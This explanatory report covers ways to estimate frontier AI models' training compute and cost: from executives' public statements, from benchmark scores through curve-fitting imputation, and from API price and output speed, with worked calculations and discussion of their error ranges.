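A year later, Ravi Belani presented Altman with larger figures in Stanford eCorner's *The Possibilities of AI* (2024), a recorded talk with a transcript. Belani, the host, said he had heard that GPT-3 cost $100 million and GPT-4 $400 million, and invited Altman to correct him. Altman agreed that costs would keep growing with each model but did not address the figures.

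Altman's silence shouldn't count as confirmation. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware for all of GPT-3's development cost $4 million, so Belani's figure for that model was probably more than ten times too high, and Altman didn't correct that either. He may not have known the amounts offhand. He then said that there was probably "some more business-minded person than me at OpenAI" who worried about the spending.

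### From "$100 million" to "a few $10M's"

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has talked about training costs often enough that his remarks can be compared. On April 12, 2024, the New York Times published his interview with the journalist Ezra Klein. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO believes leading AI models will soon cost up to ten billion dollars* quotes him as saying that current models cost "of order $100 million to train, plus or minus factor two or three", which is roughly $33 million to $300 million.

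The middle of the range agrees well with the trend in hardware costs. If the cost of the most expensive run started at $40 million for GPT-4 in March 2023 and grew 2.4-fold a year, the rate Cottier and colleagues found, it would have reached about $100 million by April 2024. But Amodei also told Klein that developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single run by the end of 2024, about five times the roughly $190 million that the trend gives for that date.

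Part of the gap could come from how the cost is defined. Cottier and colleagues took Amodei's $1 billion to be an amortized cost, the share of the hardware's value that the run uses up, but it might have been the price of the hardware. If an H100 costs $40,000 including its share of the servers and network, $1 billion buys 25,000 of them, and running those for 83 days at $2 per chip-hour costs only $100 million. At 40% utilization, training a "billion-dollar model" would take 7e26 FLOP if the billion is the cost of the run, and a tenth of that if it is the cost of the cluster. The amortized reading is still more likely, because Amodei was comparing the billion with the $100 million that existing models cost and presumably meant the same kind of cost both times.

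Secondhand accounts can make a remark even less clear. Cottier and colleagues write in their introduction that Amodei predicted "up to ten billion-dollar training runs in the next two years", which could mean ten runs at a billion dollars each or runs at ten billion each. The Decoder's headline has the second meaning.

Amodei repeated the comparison in mid-2024 on the podcast In Good Company (Norges Bank Investment Management, *Dario Amodei CEO of Anthropic*). *How Much Does It Cost to Develop and Train AI* (Shibu, 2024) reported on July 8 that he gave about $100 million for existing models and said that some in training were "more like a billion". Shibu describes the $100 million as the lower end of the range, whereas Amodei had offered it as a middle value in April.

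By the end of the year, Amodei's estimate of current training costs had risen tenfold. The Marketing AI Institute reports that he guessed, in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, that training runs cost around a billion dollars "today". Developers may have finished the runs that were under way in the summer, or he may have started counting runs in progress instead of released models.

An executive's remark about cost can be ambiguous even when there is a transcript. At the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, Amodei recalled an early forecast that AI would keep improving as the price of training a model rose to "100 million, a billion, $10 billion", and added, "which now we're getting to". The grammar doesn't make clear which of the three amounts the industry was getting to.

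Amodei gave his most useful figure, a far lower one, in his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, which Willison dates to January 29, 2025. He wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet "cost a few $10M's to train (I won't give an exact number)". Anthropic released the model in June 2024, and Amodei dated its training to between nine and twelve months before the essay. Anthropic was therefore training a model for a few tens of millions of dollars at about the time he was telling Klein that models cost around $100 million. The two statements are compatible, because he calls Sonnet "mid-sized" and the range he gave Klein went as low as $33 million.

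The scope of Amodei's remark is also clearer than that of Altman's. In a footnote about DeepSeek, Amodei distinguished the cost of training a specific model from the much higher cost of a company's research and development, and he presumably meant the first for Sonnet as well. He also denied a rumor that a larger or more expensive model had played some part in Sonnet's training. If Anthropic had used such a model to teach Sonnet, some of that model's cost would arguably belong in the total.

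### Turning the Sonnet figure into FLOP

To get training compute from dollars, we can run Epoch AI's formula for turning compute into dollars in reverse. Take "a few $10M's" to mean $20 million to $60 million, and assume H100s at $2 an hour and 40% utilization:

| Cost | Chip-hours | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 10 million | 1.4e25 FLOP |
| $60 million | 30 million | 4.3e25 FLOP |

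This threefold range reflects only the vagueness of "a few". In its work on OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI allowed for prices between $1.50 and $3 per H100-hour. With those prices and utilization of 30 to 50%, the estimate for Sonnet runs from 7e24 to 7e25 FLOP. That is a tenfold range, even though the developer's chief executive supplied the cost. Amodei didn't name the chips either, so the H100 is another assumption.

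Before the essay appeared, an analyst might have applied the $100 million from the podcast to Sonnet. That would have given 7e25 FLOP at $2 an hour, or 4e25 at $3.50. The lower estimate is still consistent with the essay, near the top of the range in the table, but this is partly luck, because the high hourly price would have offset a cost figure that was too high.

Amodei's essay also provides a ceiling on Sonnet's cost. He estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls about fourfold a year, and he puts DeepSeek-V3 about a factor of two behind the American models of a year earlier. By these estimates, V3 would normally cost about an eighth as much as those models. He calls DeepSeek's savings "on-trend at best and probably not even that", which implies that Sonnet cost no more than eight times as much as V3. DeepSeek's figure for V3 was $5.576 million, so the ceiling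 is about $45 million, or 3.2e25 FLOP.

The $45 million ceiling depends heavily on two rough multipliers. Amodei calls the factor of two "quite generous" to DeepSeek, and a factor of three would raise the ceiling to $67 million, above the range we started with. The $45 million figure is therefore little more than a reason to favor the lower half of the range.

### Ten times an unknown amount

Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, gave a ratio rather than an amount. In January 2025 he wrote of Grok 3, "Pretraining is now complete with 10X more compute than Grok 2". Tom's Hardware, which quotes the post in *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon*, inferred from the timing that xAI had used Colossus, its cluster of about 100,000 H100s.

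When an analyst multiplies an estimate by a ratio, the estimate's error carries over to the result. If an analyst thinks Grok 2 took 3e25 FLOP but could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the estimate for Grok 3 ranges from 1.5e26 to 6e26 FLOP, even if Musk's tenfold ratio is exact. The relative error is unchanged, but the range now spans 4.5e26 FLOP, 15 times the analyst's estimate for Grok 2.

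The factor of ten was probably not exact. When Grok 3 launched in February 2025, R&D World reported that Colossus was ten times as powerful as xAI's previous supercomputer, and that Musk had said the real value was closer to 15. A ratio of 15 would raise the top of the range to 9e26 FLOP. However, this ratio compares two computers, while Musk's post compared the training of two models. A cluster that is ten times as fast but runs for half as long does only five times the work, so an analyst can't convert one ratio into the other without knowing how long each training run took.

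R&D World also says that training Grok 3 "reportedly" took around 200 million GPU-hours. On 100,000 chips that is 83 days of continuous work, which is plausible. If the chips were H100s at 30 to 50% utilization, they performed 2.1e26 to 3.6e26 FLOP, and a tenfold ratio would then put Grok 2 at 2.1e25 to 3.6e25. The GPU-hours are a better basis for estimating Grok 3's compute than the ratio alone, because they don't require a figure for Grok 2. But the estimate relies on the 200 million figure, and "reportedly" leaves the source of that figure unclear.

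When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a slide in which the model used about as much pre-training compute as Grok 3. If an analyst estimates Grok 3's compute from Grok 2's, and then Grok 4's from Grok 3's, any mistake about Grok 2 carries through to both later models. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 5e26 FLOP, which would cost around $700 million at $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilization. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI warns that its estimates of Grok 4's compute and chip-hours rest largely on xAI's public statements, "which are often vague".

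The analysis then derives energy, water, emissions and cost from the chip-hours. It multiplies the estimated electricity use, about 314 million kilowatt-hours, by 0.49 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour to get 154,000 tons. This figure looks more precise than anything xAI told the public.

Analysts can also estimate an older model's training cost from a developer's comparison with a newer cluster. In late 2024 Anthropic wrote that a cluster of Amazon's chips, then under construction, would provide more than five times the computing power used to train its leading models at the time. Outsiders estimated that the new cluster was equivalent to about 250,000 H100s, so the old one was equivalent to at most 50,000. Running 50,000 H100s for two to four months at 40% utilization gives 1e26 to 2e26 FLOP and costs $140 million to $290 million at $2 per H100-hour.

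That is far too much for Claude 3.5 Sonnet if it cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Anthropic may have been referring to a larger model, or Sonnet may have used only part of the old cluster or used it for only a few weeks. An analyst who had the cluster statement but not the essay would have overestimated Sonnet's cost, possibly by a factor of ten.

### Reasons to name a high or a low figure

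A high figure can discourage competitors. Shibu's article on the podcast opens with the point that most startups won't be able to afford to join the AI race. An established developer benefits if people believe this.

High figures also help companies raise money, because a company that wants billions from investors has to explain how it would spend them. Anthropic reportedly told prospective investors in 2023 that its next model would cost $1 billion to train. Nicolai Tangen, the host of In Good Company, runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, one of the world's largest investors. A high figure can support other arguments too. At MIT, Altman was arguing that developers would have to improve their models in ways other than making them bigger, which is more persuasive if the last big model was very expensive.

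In January 2025 Amodei had reason to prefer a low figure. DeepSeek's R1 had just set off a fall of about 17% in Nvidia's share price, and many people believed that a Chinese company had done for $6 million what cost American companies billions. If Sonnet cost $20 million to $60 million, the ratio of American to Chinese cost falls from several hundred to between about 4 and 11. A small ratio supported Amodei's main argument that DeepSeek's progress gave the United States no reason to loosen its export controls on chips. For DeepSeek, he drew attention to the wider measure of cost, valuing the company's reported 50,000 chips at about $1 billion.

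The Sonnet figure may still be true. Executives can usually find a true number that suits them by choosing which model to discuss and what to count, so selective reporting is a bigger worry than made-up figures. Amodei could have been right both when he told Fridman that runs cost a billion dollars and when he wrote, about two months later, that Sonnet cost a few tens of millions. A figure that goes against the speaker's interest deserves more trust, but it's hard to find a clear example among these remarks because almost any cost suits a developer for some purpose.

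Forecasts establish even less about cost, because nobody can check them when they are made. In August 2023, Amodei expected a $10 billion model by 2025, according to Meyer. By late 2024, he was telling Fridman that runs in 2025 would cost a few billion dollars. Anthropic later put most of its 2026 models at no more than 1e26 FLOP, or about $140 million each at $2 an hour, but Amodei's forecasts were about the industry's largest runs, not Anthropic's typical ones.

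Off-the-cuff remarks can also contain factual mistakes. Amodei had said in interviews that DeepSeek owned 50,000 H100s. He corrected this in a footnote to the essay, explaining that the reports described a mixture of H100s, H800s and H20s, and that the H20 is less efficient for training. He was also relaying a SemiAnalysis report about another company, so his position at Anthropic gave the chip count no extra authority.

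The threat of legal penalties does little to keep such remarks accurate. Investors can sue over a false statement they relied on, wherever an executive made it, but it would be very hard to prove that a vague phrase like "more than that" or "a few" was false. A company takes a much larger legal risk if it states a specific amount in a securities filing and the amount is wrong.

Before using a remark in an estimate, an analyst can run through these checks:

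| Check | How to use the answer |
|---|---|
| Scope: the final run, all of development, or the hardware purchase? | Convert only the final run's share into training compute. If the speaker didn't specify, work out each reading separately. |
| A bound or a point estimate? | Use a lower bound to rule out smaller values, never as the middle of a range. For a ratio, add the uncertainty of the baseline. |
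| Past or planned? | Treat a planned cost as an intention until there is evidence that the run took place. |
| Prepared or offhand? | Prefer the written version, and look for later corrections. Find the question as well as the answer. |
| Would a false statement carry legal consequences? | Give a specific figure in a filing more weight than a round one from a stage or podcast. |

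## How is training compute inferred from benchmark scores?

Developers that don't disclose costs still publicize their models' scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, and outsiders can run many of the same tests. Models trained with more compute generally score higher, so an analyst can estimate a model's training compute from its scores. This method is called benchmark imputation.

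Epoch AI inferred compute from benchmark scores while compiling a list of models trained with at least 1e25 FLOP, the level at which the European Union's AI Act begins to impose extra duties on developers. It did this for several language models whose developers had released too little information to use either compute formula. Epoch AI warns that these estimates are more speculative than direct calculations. But nearly every model has benchmark scores, and only a few have been the subject of useful leaks or executives' remarks.

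### From a score to a number of FLOP

The analyst starts by collecting reference models, whose training compute is already known or estimated, and their scores on many benchmarks. Epoch AI's examples of benchmarks are MMLU (a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects), GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and BigCodeBench (a programming test). Its reference models include Meta's Llama 3, Nvidia's Nemotron 4 and Mistral Large. Epoch AI estimated Mistral Large's training compute, 1.1e25 FLOP, from the model's training cost and a cloud company's rental price, and any error in that estimate carries over into the estimates for other models.

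The analyst then fits a curve relating score to training compute for each benchmark. Epoch AI uses a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve. Models that are too weak for a test all score near the bottom, scores climb steeply through the middle, and they level off as models answer nearly every question correctly. The choice of curve comes from David Owen's 2024 paper for Epoch AI, *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) reports that Owen found performance moderately predictable from training compute, and forecasts especially hard before models reach the steep part of the curve.

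To estimate the compute of an undisclosed model, the analyst reads the curve in reverse. Take an invented benchmark on which the reference models follow this curve, where C is training compute in FLOP:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−2 × (log10 C − 25)))

Solving for compute gives:

log10 C = 25 + ½ × ln(score ÷ (1 − score))

| Score on the invented benchmark | Implied training compute |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0e25 FLOP |
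| 77% | 4.0e25 FLOP |
| 80% | 4.9e25 FLOP |
| 83% | 6.2e25 FLOP |
| 93% | 2.0e26 FLOP |
| 95% | 3.0e26 FLOP |
| 97% | 5.5e26 FLOP |

If a model scores 80%, give or take three points, the highest estimate of its training compute is about 1.5 times the lowest. At 95%, an error of only two points either way makes the highest estimate 2.8 times the lowest. When scores are near 100%, a few mislabeled questions or a change in the prompt's wording can double the compute estimate.

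The shape of the curve matters there too. Ho and colleagues related benchmark scores to a general measure of capability, not directly to compute, and found that a straight line that stops at 0% and 100% fit the scores about as well as a sigmoid. On the invented benchmark, a straight line with the same slope at the midpoint would give an estimate of 4.0e25 FLOP for a score of 80%, close to the sigmoid's estimate. For a score of 95%, it would give 7.9e25 FLOP, about a quarter of the sigmoid's estimate.

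The invented curve is also steeper than real ones usually are, which makes the method look more precise than it is. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) found that above 1e24 FLOP, models gain about 12 percentage points on GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA, for every tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, a six-point range in scores corresponds to a 3.2-fold range in compute, compared with 1.5-fold in the example. Below 1e24 FLOP, most models barely beat random guessing on this test, so a low score can show that a model is small but not how small. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems, the gain was 17 points per tenfold increase, but with much more scatter.

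Using many benchmarks helps with errors specific to one test. Epoch AI takes the median of the estimates, which keeps a single test near its ceiling from dominating. If three benchmarks implied 3e25, 4e25 and 4e26 FLOP, the median would be 4e25, while the mean would be about 1.6e26. The median doesn't help when something raises a model's scores on every test.

Finally, the analyst combines the result with other information about the developer. For Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Epoch AI combined estimates from benchmarks and hardware details to get 5.0e25 FLOP. For Mistral Large 2, it combined the scores with details of Mistral's training cluster and earlier model to get 2.1e25 FLOP. A public notebook, *Compute Estimation from Benchmark Scores*, demonstrates the curve-fitting.

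Sometimes Epoch AI uses performance only to rank models by training compute. Inflection, an American startup, reported that Inflection-2.5 used 40% of the compute of GPT-4, or 8.4e24 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. But Inflection-2.5 outperformed Inflection-2, for which the company had reported 1.0e25 FLOP, so Epoch AI assumed that the newer model used at least as much and entered 1.0e25. This inference is weak, because a developer can learn to train a better model with less compute. Epoch AI reasoned similarly about video generators, which have no standard benchmarks. It put OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 above 1e25 FLOP because users preferred their videos to those of Meta's Movie Gen, which used slightly less than that, and because OpenAI and Google had plenty of chips.

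### How large are the errors?

Epoch AI tested the method by cross-validation. It left a model with known compute out of the reference data, estimated that model's compute from its scores, and compared the estimate with the known value.

| Model left out | Actual compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Estimate ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0e24 | 4.6e24 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2 | 3.0e24 | 3.4e24 | 1.1 |
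| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9e24 | 1.5e25 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8e25 | 2.6e25 | 0.7 |
| Whole Llama 3 family: smallest model | 7.2e23 | 3.5e23 | 0.5 |
| Whole Llama 3 family: middle model | 6.3e24 | 2.0e25 | 3.2 |
| Whole Llama 3 family: largest model | 3.8e25 | 4.6e25 | 1.2 |

The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. That is respectable for a method that needs no inside information, but there were only seven comparisons, and more than half involved models from one company. The choice of reference models can also change an estimate by almost as much as the average error. The estimate for Llama 3.1 405B rose from 2.6e25 to 4.6e25 FLOP when Epoch AI also excluded the smaller models in the same family.

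Cross-validation also can't test the method on the models it is meant for. All the models in the table have weights that anyone can download, while the undisclosed ones mostly come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. If those companies train their models more efficiently, the method will mostly overestimate their training compute, and the typical error will be larger than 2.2.

Epoch AI used benchmark scores to estimate training compute of 1.6e25 FLOP each for Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, 3.6e25 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.8e25 for GPT-4o. Its figures for GPT-4 Turbo (2.2e25), GPT-4.5 (6.4e25) and GLM-4-Plus (3.6e25) appear to come from the same procedure. An error of a factor of 2.2 in either direction would put Claude 3 Opus between 7e24 and 3.5e25 FLOP, so it may or may not belong on a list of models above 1e25.

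An error in the compute estimate produces a proportional error in the cost estimate. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilization, the estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet implies that the final run cost about $51 million. If the compute estimate is off by up to a factor of 2.2, the cost could be anywhere from $23 million to $111 million. Amodei's "few $10M's" fits the middle of that range.

The estimate for GPT-4.5 doesn't fit other evidence nearly as well. At the same prices, the estimated 6.4e25 FLOP would cost $90 million, but Epoch AI separately put the final run at about $400 million. Even assuming $3 per hour and 30% utilization raises the cost to only $180 million. One likely reason for the gap is that the cross-validation included no model trained with more than 3.8e25 FLOP, so it didn't test the curve at 6.4e25. OpenAI may also have got a smaller improvement from its extra compute than the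 curve predicts.

### What if the models aren't equally efficient?

Estimating compute from a curve assumes that the undisclosed model turned compute into test scores about as well as the reference models did, which is called having equal algorithmic efficiency. DeepSeek-V2 got unusually high scores for the compute it used, so Epoch AI's method overestimated its compute by a factor of 4.6.

Efficiency improves over time as developers find better model designs, data and training methods. To measure how fast, Ho and colleagues first combined scores from 38 benchmarks into one capability value for each of 179 models. They then assumed that

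capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is the benefit from extra compute and b reflects the quality of the methods. They estimated k within three families of Llama models. Each family shares a training recipe, so differences in capability within it should come mainly from compute. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed level of capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, each year.

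If the reference models are one year too old, the estimate will be about six times too high. Suppose the invented curve describes last year's models, which needed 4.9e25 FLOP to score 80%, and this year's methods reach the same score with 8.2e24 FLOP. An analyst who uses last year's curve for a new model that scores 80% will estimate 4.9e25 FLOP. At the usual illustrative prices, that implies a cost of $69 million, when the developer spent $11 million.

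The sixfold rate is itself very uncertain. Across the three Llama families, the estimates ran from no gain at all to 50-fold a year. When Ho and colleagues estimated k from all models with compute data, the rate at the capability frontier fell to 2.7-fold a year, and a simple regression on compute and release date gave about 20-fold. These rates make a large difference to how quickly reference models go out of date:

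| Age of the reference models relative to the undisclosed one | Overestimate at 2.7-fold a year | At 6-fold | At 20-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.6 times | 2.4 times | 4.5 times |
| 1 year | 2.7 times | 6 times | 20 times |
| 2 years | 7.3 times | 36 times | 400 times |

At the central rate, a six-month gap causes a bias slightly larger than the average error in the cross-validation. Adding more benchmarks doesn't reduce this bias, because it affects all of them.

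Models released around the same time can also use different amounts of training compute to reach similar performance. Ho and colleagues note that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. An analyst who used Grok 4 as the reference would have overestimated GPT-5's training compute about fivefold.

On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number, Epoch AI gave Llama 3.1 405B a score of 128 and the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 a score of 137. Training took 3.8e25 FLOP for the Llama model and 3.3e24 for the original DeepSeek-V3. An estimate for DeepSeek-V3 that used the Llama model as its only reference would be more than 11 times too high.

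Epoch AI tried to reduce this bias by using only reference models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. It fitted a curve to the Llama 3 models alone and kept only those other models that scored higher than the curve predicted from their compute. This removed older models that needed a lot of compute for modest scores, which would have made the curve overestimate the compute of every recent model.

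The restriction sets a minimum efficiency for the reference models but doesn't ensure that they are as efficient as the undisclosed model. Epoch AI thought that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o were probably more efficient than Llama 3, which would make the compute estimates for those three models too high even with the restriction. An analyst can't check this directly, because measuring a model's efficiency requires its training compute, which is what the analyst is trying to estimate. The restriction can also admit a model that looks efficient only because its developer trained it for the tests.

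A minimum based on Llama 3, whose first models came out in April 2024, also goes out of date. Epoch AI declined to estimate Gemini 2.0 Pro's training compute from its benchmark scores because Google released it later than the other models, in February 2025, and the estimate would probably have been too high. Epoch concluded only that training had probably used more than 1e25 FLOP, since the model performed at least as well as Gemini 1.5 Pro and Google had the chips to do so.

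### Scores that rise without more pre-training

Developers can raise a model's scores in several ways without a matching increase in the compute used for its final training run. The compute estimate will be too high if the undisclosed model has benefited more from these methods than the reference models have, and too low if it has benefited less.

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model partly on the outputs of another, usually stronger, "teacher" model. The student benefits from the teacher's training without repeating it, so its benchmark scores suggest more compute than its own training run used. However, an estimate of what it would cost to build the student from nothing should include some of the teacher's compute, and the inflated figure might be closer to that total.

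Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main analysis for this reason, but they caution that developers often don't disclose distillation. They suggest that OpenAI may have partly distilled o3 from GPT-4.5, and that many recent models probably learned from synthetic data from other models. Including the distilled models lowered their estimate of yearly efficiency gains only slightly, from sixfold to fivefold. But that estimate is an average over many models, and the error for one heavily distilled model could be much larger.

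Reinforcement learning is a bigger problem for recent models. Developers use it to train reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. But Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

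Imputing o3's training compute from GPT-4o's with the formula from Ho and colleagues would give a figure that is far too high. On their scale, GPT-4o has a capability of 1.77 and o3 has 2.51. With k at 0.168, this difference of 0.74 corresponds to about 80 times as much training compute. Epoch AI estimates 3.8e25 FLOP for GPT-4o, so o3 would have taken 3e27, six times the estimate for Grok 4. Reinforcement learning counts toward the training total, but OpenAI would have had to use dozens of times more compute on it than on pre-training for that figure to be right.

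Reasoning models use extra compute each time they answer, so part of their high score reflects inference rather than training. For this reason, Epoch AI doesn't apply the method to o1, o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. It thinks the small reasoning models o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini probably took less than 1e25 FLOP to train, yet o4-mini scores 145 on the Capabilities Index, eight points above GPT-4.5.

Pretraining loss, unlike benchmark scores, doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. But it does depend on algorithmic efficiency, and outsiders can rarely measure it on comparable data. OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models on a fixed sample from its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss had fallen about seven times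 faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. More compute, better methods or both could produce such a change, so an analyst can't infer the number of FLOP from the loss curve alone.

A developer might also train a model on the kinds of questions in a popular benchmark, which raises its score more than its general ability. Ho and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing nine benchmarks on which major developers had reported results with ten on which they had not. Models appeared 0.12 capability units stronger on the first group. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but an increase of that size would double a compute estimate if it affected only the model whose compute is being estimated.

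Benchmark scores could also lead to underestimates of training compute. Epoch AI mentions some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimize for benchmarks more aggressively than developers of closed models. Open-weight models make up much of the reference data because their developers are more likely to disclose training compute. If their scores are inflated, the curve matches a given score with too little compute, and the estimate for a closed model whose score isn't inflated will be too low.

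Contamination is a related problem, in which test questions or answers end up in the training data. The model can then recall an answer it couldn't have worked out. The longer a test has been public, the more copies of its questions a developer might collect by accident, so newer models are more exposed and estimates of their training compute are more likely to be too high. Switching to a new or private test reduces the risk, but fewer reference models will have scores on it, and those scores may all be close to zero.

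### Circular estimates

When Epoch AI analyzes how benchmark performance depends on compute, it excludes compute estimates that are based on benchmarks. If such an estimate is plotted against the scores that produced it, the point will land close to the curve used to make the estimate, whether or not the estimate is right. Adding many of these points would make the relationship look tighter than it is.

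The same mistake would hide improvements in efficiency. The model that scored 80% on the invented benchmark used only 8.2e24 FLOP, but imputation assigns it 4.9e25, which is what the older models needed. Because this estimate assumes that efficiency has not changed, a researcher who used it would conclude that methods had not improved, when they had become six times as efficient.

To help others avoid this, Epoch AI's database records how it obtained each compute figure, and users can filter by method. The filter may miss indirect cases. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5e26 FLOP for Claude Opus 4 starts from the likely compute of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and assumes that Anthropic scaled up from there. Epoch AI had estimated Claude 3.5 Sonnet's compute partly from its benchmark scores, so the Claude Opus 4 estimate could be partly circular even though it doesn't directly use that model's own scores. Researchers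 can catch such cases by tracing each estimate back to its original evidence before using it to study performance.

### Does Epoch AI still use the method?

Epoch AI still documents benchmark imputation, and *Records*, the guide to its database, still includes the field for estimation methods. Its *Changelog*, whose latest entry is from July 2025, lists no change to the procedure. The database has a compute figure for 1,429 of its 3,731 models. Epoch AI last updated the database on November 24, 2026, according to *AI scaling*.

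It is less clear how often Epoch AI applies the method to new models. On its list of models trained with more than 1e25 FLOP, the most recent whose estimate appears to come from benchmark scores is GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. Most leading models since then have been reasoning models, which Epoch AI excludes, so the method is best suited to models from roughly 2023 and 2024.

The Epoch Capabilities Index grew out of the work by Ho and colleagues, but it hasn't replaced imputation, because it doesn't estimate compute. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula behind it:

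expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

The curve is again a sigmoid, but its horizontal axis is capability instead of compute. Epoch AI estimates each benchmark's difficulty and slope and each model's capability together from the scores. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI assumes nothing about training compute or release dates in this calculation, so researchers can compare the index with known compute figures without the circularity that affects imputed figures.

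Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists the index's 59 benchmarks and explains that the group rescales scores so that random guessing counts as zero. The group also lowers the maximum score for tests with known errors. One example is the first version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, where 43% of the problems in the first three tiers had errors. A model needs at least four benchmark scores to be included, and any two included models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark.

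An analyst could estimate compute from the index by combining it with the formula that links capability to compute. Ho and colleagues put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81 and GPT-5 at 2.65 on their scale, and the same two models score 130 and 150 on the index. With k at 0.168, a tenfold increase in compute therefore corresponds to about nine index points.

The results would not be precise, since the 90% interval for Llama 3.1 405B on the index runs from 115 to 131, which corresponds to a 60-fold range in compute. The efficiency problem also remains. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, scores 150, or 22 points above Llama 3.1 405B. Using the Llama model as the reference, that gap would imply about 1e28 FLOP, yet Anthropic put most of the models it released in 2026 at no more than 1e26 FLOP. According to backslashN, that figure includes post-training.

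## Can a model's price and speed reveal its training compute?

A developer that doesn't disclose a model's size still has to publish its price, and anyone with an account can measure its speed. Price and speed both depend on how much computation each token requires, which depends on the number of active parameters. An analyst can therefore try to estimate the model's size from these, and then its training compute. The method doesn't use benchmark scores, so in principle it also works on reasoning models.

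### From a price to a number of FLOP

To estimate the serving cost, the analyst subtracts an assumed gross margin from the price per million tokens. The gross margin is the share of the price the developer keeps after paying for the computers that serve the model. Dividing the serving cost by the price of a chip-hour gives the chip time, and multiplying the chip time by the chip's peak speed and utilization gives the FLOP performed. A model needs 2 FLOP per active parameter to process a token, so the number of active parameters, N, is half the FLOP per token.

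The analyst then needs the number of training tokens, which the price says nothing about. The usual solution is to assume a ratio, r, of training tokens to active parameters. The model then trained on r × N tokens, and the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token becomes:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × (r × N) = 6 × r × N²

Any error in N is squared in the compute estimate, because the number of training tokens in the formula is proportional to model size. If the value used for N is double the true value, the compute estimate is four times what it should be.

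Suppose a developer charges $5 per million input tokens and keeps a margin of 80%, so the serving cost is $1. At $2 per H100-hour, that buys 1,800 seconds. At 40% utilization the chip performs 7.1e17 FLOP in that time, or 7.1e11 per token, which implies 356 billion active parameters. With 60 training tokens per parameter, training took 4.6e25 FLOP. Other margins give very different answers:

| Assumed margin | Serving cost per million tokens | Active parameters | Training compute |
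|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | $1.50 | 534 billion | 1.0e26 FLOP |
| 80% | $1.00 | 356 billion | 4.6e25 FLOP |
| 90% | $0.50 | 178 billion | 1.1e25 FLOP |

Even if we know that a company's margin is between 70% and 90%, our estimate of training compute still spans a ninefold range.

The example uses input tokens because a model processes a whole prompt in parallel, which keeps the chips busy with arithmetic. The model generates output tokens one at a time, and the bottleneck there is usually memory.

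### Why output speed limits size

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can move data from its memory to the circuits that do the arithmetic. To generate a token, the chips have to read the model's parameters from memory, so a larger model takes longer. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, a paper from Epoch AI, gives the time per token on a single chip as the larger of two quantities:

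reading time = bytes per parameter × parameters ÷ memory bandwidth

arithmetic time = 2 × parameters × batch size ÷ arithmetic speed

The batch size is the number of requests the chip serves at once. Each time the chip reads the parameters, it uses them for every request in the batch, so a larger batch lowers the cost per token. It doesn't slow responses until the arithmetic takes longer than reading the parameters.

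An H100 reads about 3.3 trillion bytes per second. A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each would need 42 milliseconds per token, or 24 tokens per second, even if it fitted in one chip's memory. Developers increase the speed by spreading the model over many chips, each of which reads its own share. But the chips must then exchange results several times in every layer, and the time this takes grows with the number of chips, so adding more eventually makes the model slower. In a simplified version of Erdil's model, the maximum speed on H100s is 234 tokens per second for Llama 3 70B, 148 for GPT-3 and 56 for GPT-4 with its leaked design, which would take 173 chips.

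Erdil also derives a rule of thumb for models without experts: the shortest possible time per token grows with the square root of the parameter count. Starting from 400 tokens per second for Llama 3 8B, the rule predicts 135 for a 70-billion-parameter model and 56 for a 405-billion-parameter one, consistent with what the fastest providers using Nvidia chips achieved. But using the rule to estimate training compute from speed magnifies errors, because size varies with the inverse square of speed, and training compute with the square of size. Misjudging the speed by a factor of two therefore changes the compute estimate by a factor of 16.

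For a mixture-of-experts model, speed and price are evidence about different parameter counts. The amount of arithmetic depends on the active parameters. But in a large batch, almost every expert will have at least one token that needs it, so the chips read nearly all the parameters. Output speed therefore mostly limits how many total parameters the model could have.

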